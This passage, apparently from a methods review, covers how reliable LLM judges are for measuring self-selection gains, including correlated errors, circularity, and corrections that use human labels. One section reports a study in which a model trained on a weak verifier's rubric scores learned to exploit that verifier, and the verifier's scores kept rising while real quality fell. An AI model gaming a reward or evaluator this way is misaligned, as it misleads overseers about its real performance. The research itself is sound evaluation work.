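- The effect of model family was inconsistent. Errors were slightly less correlated within families than across them on RewardBench 2, but more correlated within families on UltraFeedback.
- Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

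More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench 2 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. This effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. The three were still a more accurate panel than the ten small judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the small judges, counting ties as wrong.

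The figure of 0.56 may also be too high. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because models such as GPT-4o and Claude helped produce some of its labels. When a label is wrong, judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 5% of pairs. Each judge would then appear 92% accurate, and the measured error correlation would be 0.33 even though their actual mistakes are independent.

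Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, which hardly changed the correlation among the small judges. But those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would matter little. Better evidence comes from the safety questions, where the correlation among the same three frontier judges was 0.60.

Overlapping errors can also make a small gain look statistically significant. In one category, a test that counted all ten votes on each pair as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of simulated studies, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. A study with a panel should therefore combine the votes on each prompt into a single observation. The choice of judges also affects the results. In the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, where judges favored their own families, the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes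 relative to a balanced panel.

### Why an independent panel can still be circular

The effective number describes how much the judges' errors overlap with one another, but circularity depends on how much they overlap with the selector's. If a study averages the scores of several evaluators, and their noise is independent of the selector's, the earlier formula for the real share of a gain becomes

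real share = Cov(q, s) / [Cov(q, s) + average of Cov(b<sub>j</sub>, s)]

where b<sub>j</sub> is the bias of judge j. In the earlier worked example, a related judge whose bias had covariance 0.5 with the selector's gave a real share of 2/3. A panel of such judges also gives 2/3.

A panel can report a false gain even if its judges are independent of one another. Suppose four judges have unrelated biases, each with variance 1, and the selector's bias is half their sum. The selector's bias then also has variance 1, and its covariance with each judge's bias is 0.5. A third of the gain the panel reports is false, although its effective number of judges is four.

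Adding unrelated judges to a panel dilutes the shared bias. If half the panel had no bias in common with the selector, the average covariance would fall to 0.25 and the real share of the measured gain would rise to 0.8. The unrelated half alone would give a share of 1, with somewhat more noise. Reporting each judge's result separately is therefore more informative than publishing only the average, because a gain that shrinks under the least related judge may come partly from shared bias.

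Neither panel study measured these covariances with a selector or tested best-of-n, where all the candidates come from one model and the errors might overlap more or less than they did in those studies.

### Checking a trained model with a three-family panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judges to check a model trained on another judge's scores. Each medical or science prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming three symptoms of a disease. A language model, called the verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

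In each field, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers against the same rubrics. The panel credited a criterion only if all three models marked it as met.

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose almost to the end of training, but the panel's score did not. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The panel's scores thus confirmed the early gain but showed that the later gain in training reward was false. With the strong verifier, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

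Mahmoud and colleagues also define an exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they take the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
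| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise on medical prompts with the weak verifier. Typical errors included crediting an answer that met only one of two required conditions and treating an implied claim as stated.

The rise in the share of new credits given by mistake may overstate how much the model learned to exploit the verifier. A noisy verifier sometimes credits a criterion by mistake even without exploitation, and these mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once the model stops improving. The growing gap between the training reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence of exploitation.

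GPT-4.1 also graded the models on HealthBench, whose medical criteria come from physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, the unanimous panel reached a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight) of 80.5 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 alone reached 80.9 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2. Three judges were therefore no more accurate than one, as expected given their overlapping errors. The strong verifier was about as accurate as the panel, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

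### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

The panel was expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needed no other judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same model then computed the probability of each answer twice, with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

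The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric.

Within each training run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak verifier, the gap could therefore be used to decide roughly when to stop training, while the training reward could not. Two quantities that both improve early in training can easily be highly correlated, so the closeness of the peaks is stronger evidence that the gap tracks the panel's score.

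The gap measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so if the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will too. A self-selecting system could use the gap only if it had a detailed rubric for each prompt, and a rubric that the model wrote itself would bring back the model's biases.

### The same judges with a different question

In the run with the strong verifier on medical prompts, the panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but the same judges favored the original model on 78.4% when they could not.

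The judges without the rubric also scored each answer on a 7-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help explain the result. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model met more of the criteria that rewarded presence (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Any judge that applied these rubrics correctly would have reported a gain, whichever company built it. A selector and an evaluator can therefore share a bias through their instructions alone.

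The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. Its prompt instructed the judges to score conciseness and relevance separately, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No people compared the two models' answers, so the experiment cannot show which verdict users would agree with. The split was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points and the judges without a rubric favored the original model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

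These models trained on another model's verdicts, so the exact rates do not transfer to self-selection. But a model that grades itself may well be a weak verifier. Qwen3 30B, a candidate verifier, agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria and wrongly credited almost all the rest. Leniency that raised every answer's score equally would not change which answer is chosen. The late decline took hundreds of training steps to appear, so it is less of a concern for best-of-n with an unchanged model. The problem with shared instructions applies to both training and best-of-n.

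### When a different judge does help

Some gains remain when an unrelated judge does the scoring. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that improved the instructions of a system that researches questions and cites sources. On 12 test tasks, it reports a gain of 0.069 with the study's usual judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different provider. Twelve tasks are too few to say that the gain was larger with Claude, but the usual judges' model family does not seem to have caused the gain.

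Best-of-n results on open-ended tasks are also favorable. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3 30B chose among 4 to 40 answers, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the choice. The chosen answers beat a single answer in all 32 settings, including those where the selector was Qwen, which is from a different family than the grader.

The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. This growth is not separate evidence of quality, because the earlier formula predicts a factor of about 2.1 whenever the selector's and evaluator's scores are positively related, whether they share an ability to recognize good answers or only a bias.

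The clearest case where changing the model family mattered involves reports with citations. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate the questions and answers, called nuggets, that a good report should cover. A language model summarizes relevant documents and writes nuggets from them. The method then merges duplicates and keeps the 20 most useful nuggets for each topic. Another program checks how many of these a report covers.

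An evaluation of 59 systems from a 2025 TREC test included ten that had used Llama to generate nuggets while writing their reports. When Llama also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation, these ten systems received inflated scores and stood apart from the rest. They no longer stood apart when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the evaluation nuggets instead. The ranking of all 59 systems also came closer to the one based on human-written nuggets, with Kendall's τ rising from 0.32 to 0.73.

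Li and colleagues credit the combination of a different model family and nuggets drawn from documents. The documents alone were not enough, because the Llama version used them too. Claude may also have written better nuggets in general, which would raise the overall correlation without affecting circularity. The inflated scores of the ten Llama-based systems are more specific evidence of circularity.

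The advantage was smaller when people also decided which nuggets each report covered. Kendall's τ was then 0.505 for both versions, although Claude's nuggets scored higher on a measure that gave more weight to the top of the ranking (0.38 against 0.29).

Source documents can also help an existing panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) starts from the finding that judges may miss the same factual errors, and checks verdicts against evidence when the risk of false agreement is high. For the tenant's question, that would mean looking up the legal notice period instead of asking a fourth model whether the reply seems correct.

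Li and colleagues expect that if the ten systems had used Claude, the Claude-written nuggets would have inflated their scores instead. Whether a judge is independent therefore depends on which systems it scores, and a benchmark with one fixed judge can lose that independence as soon as developers select or train with the same model.

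## Does agreement with human rankings show that a judge can be trusted here?

High agreement with human rankings shows that a judge can put different models in roughly the right order when scores are averaged over many prompts. To measure a gain from self-selection, the judge must also tell apart several answers by one model to the same prompt, and its scores must stay accurate after a selector has picked among those answers. A judge can rank models almost perfectly without meeting either of these requirements.

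### The case for model judges

Defenders of model judges can point to their close agreement with people's votes. In 2024, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's, where 1 means the same order. Dubois and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.98 by correcting for length, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, reported 89.1% agreement between Arena-Hard and the votes on 20 leading models.

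The latest figures are at least as good. On July 30, 2026, Arena, the company that now runs the site, introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes to score new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. When two models' scores differed by more than 10 points, AutoEval identified the better one over 90% of the time. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can detect quite small differences.

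However, most self-selection papers don't use a judge like AutoEval. Arena reports that AutoEval's reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5. Prompted judges have a mixed recent record. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five of them re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. Cohen's κ measures agreement on individual verdicts, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

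| Judge | κ with single votes | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the small one did, possibly because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. Han and Kim did not test that explanation, but a low correlation with votes does not prove that a judge is bad. Agreement also depends on the task. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports Spearman correlations with human panels of typically 0.35 or lower.

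A separate defence is that model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the two rates were 65% and 66%. It would be unreasonable to demand much more agreement from a model than from a person.

An agreement rate measures how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each disagree with careful users on 20 of 100 pairs. The first judge's errors are unrelated to length, while the second picks the longer answer in all 20. Both agree with the users on 80 pairs, but only the second will inflate the measured gain from a selector that favors long answers.

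Agreement is also lower on more recent answers. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share preferences that voters don't, or the votes may be noisy, because each comparison has only one vote.

### Why ranking models is easier

Han and Kim's table shows that weak single verdicts can add up to a good ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual votes, yet they ordered the nine models almost as the voters did. People preferred one model by a clear margin in 23 pairs, and for 22 of these, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to reproduce the human preference reliably. Errors that don't depend on which model wrote the answer cancel out over many prompts. They can't cancel out when a selector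 picks a reply for the tenant, because it makes only one decision.

An evaluation can also correlate highly with a human leaderboard without using any open-ended answers. On 13 models, Auto-Arena, an automated evaluation project, found a Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.903 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.901 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU scores predict votes because models that do well on exams tend to write better answers. But an exam gives each model a single score, so it can't help choose among the chatbot's four replies. Part of a model judge's correlation could likewise come from differences in overall ability between models.

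Judges agree less with human rankings when the models are close in quality. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that agreement dropped sharply when they compared only models with similar Arena ratings, even after leaving out pairs that the human votes could not separate. A system with self-selection is usually close in quality to the same system without it. Gao and colleagues also found that the judges best at picking the better of two answers were not always the best at ranking models. For search systems, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls it an open question whether model judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. Clarke and Dietz saw rank agreement drop among top systems, which adds to that doubt.

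An invented example shows how much the two abilities can differ. Five models write answers whose average quality, as judged by careful users, is 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 points. Each model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge scores each answer by taking the average quality of the model that wrote it, then adding or subtracting points for tone. These tone points also have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to the answer's quality.

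Over 500 prompts, the standard error of each model's average score is 10/√500 = 0.45 points. The models are 5 points apart, so the judge will practically always rank all five correctly. But four answers by the same model share that model's average, so only tone determines which one the judge scores highest. The judge picks the best answer 25% of the time, the same as chance, and the real gain is zero.

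Suppose the 60-point model uses this judge to choose among four answers, and the same judge scores the chosen answer. The model's average score rises by 1.03 × 10 = 10.3 points, to 70.3. It now ties the best model on the leaderboard, but users get answers no better than before.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, comes close to this in practice. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used it to score five systems' answers to 4,961 prompts. Its uncorrected scores ordered 90.9% of system pairs the same way GPT-5's scores did. In a later test, Landesberg used it to choose among answers to the same prompt, and its choices captured only 2% of the possible gain, as measured by GPT-5.2's scores.

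### Landesberg's test of best-of-four selection

Landesberg's main study measures this second ability on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two of them under the same instructions and a third under different instructions, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer separately.

The main outcome is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices capture:

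recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices)

Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice, and it can be negative. In Landesberg's earlier example, where one of the four answers was far better than the rest, a judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27% because that answer is below the average of the four.

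| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all answers | 0.47 | – |
| Correlation between answers to the same prompt | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Best answer chosen (25% by chance) | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |

The overall correlation is much higher than the within-prompt one because the judge and the reference mostly agree about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Without ties, the earlier formula would predict a recovery of 27%. The actual recovery was lower, probably because the judge gave its top score to more than one answer on nearly every prompt.

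Easy comparisons can make a judge look more reliable than it is on hard ones. The dataset also has a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

In one test, the judge had to choose the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs. Recovery rose from 21.1% when it scored the answers separately to 61.2% when it compared them directly. About 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful answer, which makes overall recovery higher than it would be for close pairs.

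The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair of four candidates. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason to test a judge with the same number of candidates and the same procedure that the system will use.

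### Who produced the reference scores?

A model almost certainly produced the reference scores. Landesberg says only that they were stored with the dataset from an earlier project. That project appears to be Landesberg and Narayan's, since the prompts come from the same site and the five sources of answers match. Landesberg and Narayan got their reference scores from GPT-5, which graded each answer once, and used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

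The later paper names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge. If that is right, the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself. The judge's scores may instead have come from GPT-4.1-nano. Landesberg's separate test of that model gave nearly the same correlations, 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts. The later paper also reports that GPT-5 judged at temperature 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan could not use with GPT-5. The paper does not resolve the mismatch.

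The 24-prompt pilot, which used fresh samples from one model, is closer to real best-of-n but has the same limitation, because GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, picked the best of Llama 3.3 70B's four answers 27.4% of the time.

These results therefore show how well one model's scores predict another's choices, and users might have gained more or less than 21%. The comparison between judges is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-5.2 did far better than the other four judges, but if GPT-5 produced the reference scores, some of that lead may come from preferences the two models share.

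Agreement about which prompts get higher scores will raise an overall correlation whether the reference grades come from a person or a model. Landesberg's mathematics test, which had an answer key, showed the same gap between the overall correlation (0.38) and the correlation within problems (0.30). The gap was smaller there because only 30% of the variation in correctness lay between problems.

### Before and after selection

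Even a good within-prompt correlation can weaken once a developer selects or trains for a high score. Dubois and colleagues use length to explain why. At first, the answers people prefer may tend to be longer, so a judge that relies on length predicts votes well. Once developers optimize for the judge, answers get longer without getting better, and length stops being a useful sign of quality. Developers could exploit the uncorrected AlpacaEval this way even though its correlation with human votes was 0.94.

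Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a judge's accuracy carries over to new answers. They used one system's answers to fit a conversion from GPT-4.1-nano's scores to GPT-5's, then applied it to four other systems' answers to the same prompts. The conversion worked for three of them, but for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful system, the converted scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a programming experiment with GPT-4o-mini judging its own code, the converted scores were too high by 0.065.

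Neither experiment involved best-of-n, and an intentionally bad system is an extreme case, but they show that a judge's accuracy can change when the prompts stay the same and only the answers differ. AutoEval's high correlation comes from ordinary answers by new models, so it could also fall if a developer used the same reward model to choose which answers to return.

### What a validation study has to match

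A judge's agreement with human rankings can support a reported gain from self-selection only if the ranked answers all come from the same generator. When they come from many models, a judge can agree with people just by recognizing which model is stronger. The prompts should also match the intended use, because agreement on general chat questions is weak evidence of agreement on marketing copy or a tenant's legal problem.

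People also need to rate answers that the selector has picked, since those are most likely to contain errors that the selector and judge share. In the five-model example, human ratings of randomly chosen answers would match the judge's average for each model to within about a point, but human ratings of the selected answers would show that the judge overrated them by 10.3 points.

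## How can a study measure the real part of a gain?

A study can measure the real gain by asking people to compare the selected answer with a random answer from the same model, without telling them which is which. This takes several hundred prompts, whereas the human checks described earlier used 50 or 60. A model judge can reduce the number of human ratings a study needs, but usually by less than half.

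### Comparing the selected answer with a random one

For each prompt, the model writes the usual candidates plus one extra answer with the same settings. The selector picks one of the candidates, and a rater compares the pick with the extra answer, shown in random order and with the same formatting. The extra answer is, on average, as good as a random candidate, so the comparison measures the real gain as defined earlier. Comparing the pick with a rejected candidate instead would exaggerate the gain, by a third with four candidates, because the average of the rejected candidates excludes the pick.

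The prompts should reflect the intended use, and the developers should not have used them to choose or tune the selector. The raters must be able to recognize a good answer. For the tenant's question, they could be tenants with plenty of time and a summary of the relevant law. Many products return the greedy answer by default, so a second comparison with that answer would show whether sampling and selection together are worthwhile. A study of self-rewarding training would compare the trained model with the original and with a copy trained on randomly ordered pairs. The comparison with the copy would show how much of the gain depends on the judge.

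Let p be the true share of decided pairs (those without a tie) in which people prefer the selected answer. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%, the study needs

number of decided pairs = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

This gives about 195 pairs if p is 60%, 780 if it is 55% and 4,900 if it is 52%. With 50 decided pairs, a study can reliably detect only a preference of about 69% or more.

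Ties increase the number of prompts needed. The volunteers in Wu and colleagues' study saw no difference in 60% of the best-of-n pairs. At that rate, a study would need about 1,950 prompts to get 780 pairs that aren't ties.

More careful raters can reduce the number of decided pairs a study needs. In the earlier worked example, a real gain of 0.59 produced a win rate of 61.6% with consistent evaluators and 55.9% with noisier ones. Detecting the 61.6% win rate takes about 145 decided pairs, while detecting the 55.9% win rate takes about 560.

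### Finding the source of the gain

The same raters can also compare answers chosen or edited to remove one possible cause of the gain. The pick-the-longest baseline shows how large a gain length alone could produce. For a length-matched comparison, researchers pair each selected answer with the rejected candidate closest to it in length. If raters still prefer the selected answers, length cannot be the only cause. This comparison does not measure the overall gain, because the matched answers are no longer a random sample.

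Another program can rewrite both answers in one style, with instructions to keep every claim. If the evaluator's preference then disappears, style may have caused it, but the rewriting could also have improved the content of the weaker answer. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the rewrites for added, missing or corrected facts.

If people also rate every candidate for some prompts, the study can calculate recovery, the share of the possible gain that the selector captured.

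### Crossing several selectors with several evaluators

A grid of selectors and evaluators can show whether a judge measures larger gains for its own choices. All the selectors choose from the same candidates, and every evaluator gives fresh scores to every selected answer and a random candidate. Each cell contains one selector's gain as measured by one evaluator, divided by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores within a prompt. This division puts all the evaluators on a common scale. The same model is both selector and evaluator in each cell on the grid's diagonal.

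The values in this example are invented, with human ratings in the last column:

| Selector | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.1** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | **1.0** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.3 |

Each judge reports 0.3 more for its own choices than the other two judges do. In real data, some selectors are better than others and some evaluators are more generous, so the usual calculation removes both effects:

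residual = cell − row average − column average + overall average

For judge A's own choices, the residual is 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.2. This is smaller than the true excess of 0.3 because the diagonal cell also raises the averages. With k judges, the residual is (1 − 1/k) times the excess, or two thirds of it here.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) applies this calculation to eleven models that graded one another's conversations. All eleven diagonal residuals were positive, averaging 2.6 points, and the weakest model had the largest, at 12.9. That grid pairs judges with authors, but the arithmetic is the same for selectors.

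The uncorrected diagonal, where each model judges its own answers, can be misleading, as in the four-family experiment. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three models looked for errors in their own and each other's answers. They were one point more accurate on their own answers, but all three found Grok's answers the hardest to assess. *Eval-Pair Matrix* therefore compares each judge with the other two on the same answer.

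A small excess on the diagonal does not rule out a bias that all the model judges share. In the invented grid, such a bias adds 0.3 to all nine model-judge cells, so the residuals don't change. Only a comparison with the human column reveals it. Selector A's gain is 0.8 when measured with judge B or C, but 0.5 when measured with human judges.

Cells off the diagonal can also be biased, because a judge may favor models from its own family. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Researchers should therefore mark cells that pair related models as well as those that pair identical ones.

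Deleting the diagonal creates another problem, because each row's average then comes from a different set of judges. *CompanionBench* (2026) reports that this moved the model Opus from second to first place on the benchmark's English part, because its average no longer included the score from its own family's judge, which graded harshly.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many items with human verdicts on a random subset:

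corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all items + average (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labeled items

A verdict is 1 if the selected answer wins and 0 if it loses. If the judge favors selected answers too often, the second term is negative and removes the excess. Researchers do not need to know whether length, style or something else caused the bias.

Suppose a judge prefers the selected answer to a random one on 68% of 2,000 prompts. People then judge a random 200 of these pairs, with no ties:

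| | Judge prefers selected | Judge prefers random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer selected | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| People prefer random | 44 | 40 | 84 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 136 of the 200 labeled pairs, or 68%. This rate is realistic, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found 68.34% agreement between a model judge and human preferences. On the labeled pairs, people preferred the selected answer 58% of the time, and the judge preferred it 70% of the time. The judge's uncorrected win rate is also 68%, so the corrected win rate is 68 + (58 − 70) = 56%.

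Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. The human verdict minus the judge's is −1 in 44 pairs, +1 in 20 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.32 − 0.12² = 0.306. Treating the labeled pairs as a separate sample, the standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 2,000 + 0.306 / 200) = 0.040

The basic correction has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 3.5 points, so the correction is less precise than ignoring the judge.

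A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

weighted estimate = human win rate + λ · (judge's win rate on all items − judge's win rate on the labeled items)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the basic correction. The best λ here is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge verdicts, or 0.074/0.21 = 0.35. The estimate is then 58 + 0.35 × (68 − 70) = 57.3%.

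| Method | Win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 68.0% | 1.0 | 66.0% to 70.0% |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 58.0% | 3.5 | 51.2% to 64.8% |
| Basic correction | 56.0% | 4.0 | 48.1% to 63.9% |
| Weighted correction | 57.3% | 3.3 | 50.8% to 63.8% |

The interval for the judge's own figure excludes all three other estimates, even though that figure looks the most precise. Measured in points above 50%, the real share of the gain is 7.3/18, or about 0.4. The interval for the weighted estimate allows a share anywhere from 0.04 to 0.77, so 200 labels are enough to suggest the gain is real but not to measure its size well. Noise in the human verdicts could also make the share look too small.

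The labels help more if researchers use the judge's scores to choose which pairs people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend sorting the items into groups by judge score, labeling the same proportion of each group, and averaging the human verdicts with each group weighted by its size. When they did this with ten groups in their main tests, the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

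*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling sometimes helped, but could increase the error when the judge was confident about items on which human verdicts varied.

### Why the labels must cover selected answers

People must rate answers taken after selection, as they must when validating a judge. If they instead compared pairs of random answers from the same model, with one answer in each pair labeled "first" at random, people and the judge would each prefer the first answer about half the time, however biased the judge was. The average difference between their verdicts would be about zero, so it would not correct the judge's win rate of 68%.

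Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, fails in a similar way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to estimate the share of good answers:

share of good answers = (a + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here, a is the share of answers the judge approves, q<sub>1</sub> is the share of good answers it approves, and q<sub>0</sub> is the share of bad answers it rejects. Lee and colleagues show that the method still works when the share of good answers changes, provided q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> stay the same.

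Selection changes both q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub>. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.7. The judge then approves 45% + 15% = 60% of answers, and three quarters of those are good. If a system returns only the answers this judge approves, the same judge will approve all of them. With the error rates from before selection, the formula gives (1 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 117% good answers, but the true figure is 75%.

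A judge's error rates can also differ between models when nobody has selected the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 judging Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 judging Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. An evaluation of self-selection therefore needs labels for both the selected and the unselected answers, or direct comparisons between them.

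Methods without human labels, such as the MINTADJUST correction or the self-internalization gap, cannot replace these ratings.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most double the effective number of human labels. With 200 human labels, even unlimited verdicts from such a judge give no more precision than 400 human labels would alone.

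The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, a random sample of labeled items, and any unbiased method that uses only the judge's scores and the human ones. Using the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 1/2 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than people approve the model's answers.

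Suppose people approve 90 of a model's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 90. In the most informative case, the judge rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, ρ² is 0.44, and the human labels give at most the precision of 1.8 times as many labels. A judge that approved every answer would also agree with people on 90, but it would provide no information.

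The condition often fails when people compare selected and random answers. In the earlier example, the judge's agreement rate of 68% is higher than the selected answers' human win rate of 58%, so the theorem does not guarantee a limit of two. The general formula still applies, and ρ² is only 0.107. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a version that allows for a limited number of judge verdicts:

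effective number of labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

With m = 200 labeled pairs out of N = 2,000, the result is 221, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts add about as much information as 21 more human verdicts would.

If the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is about 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. Doubling the value of the labels would then require agreement above 85%, more than the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found between human experts.

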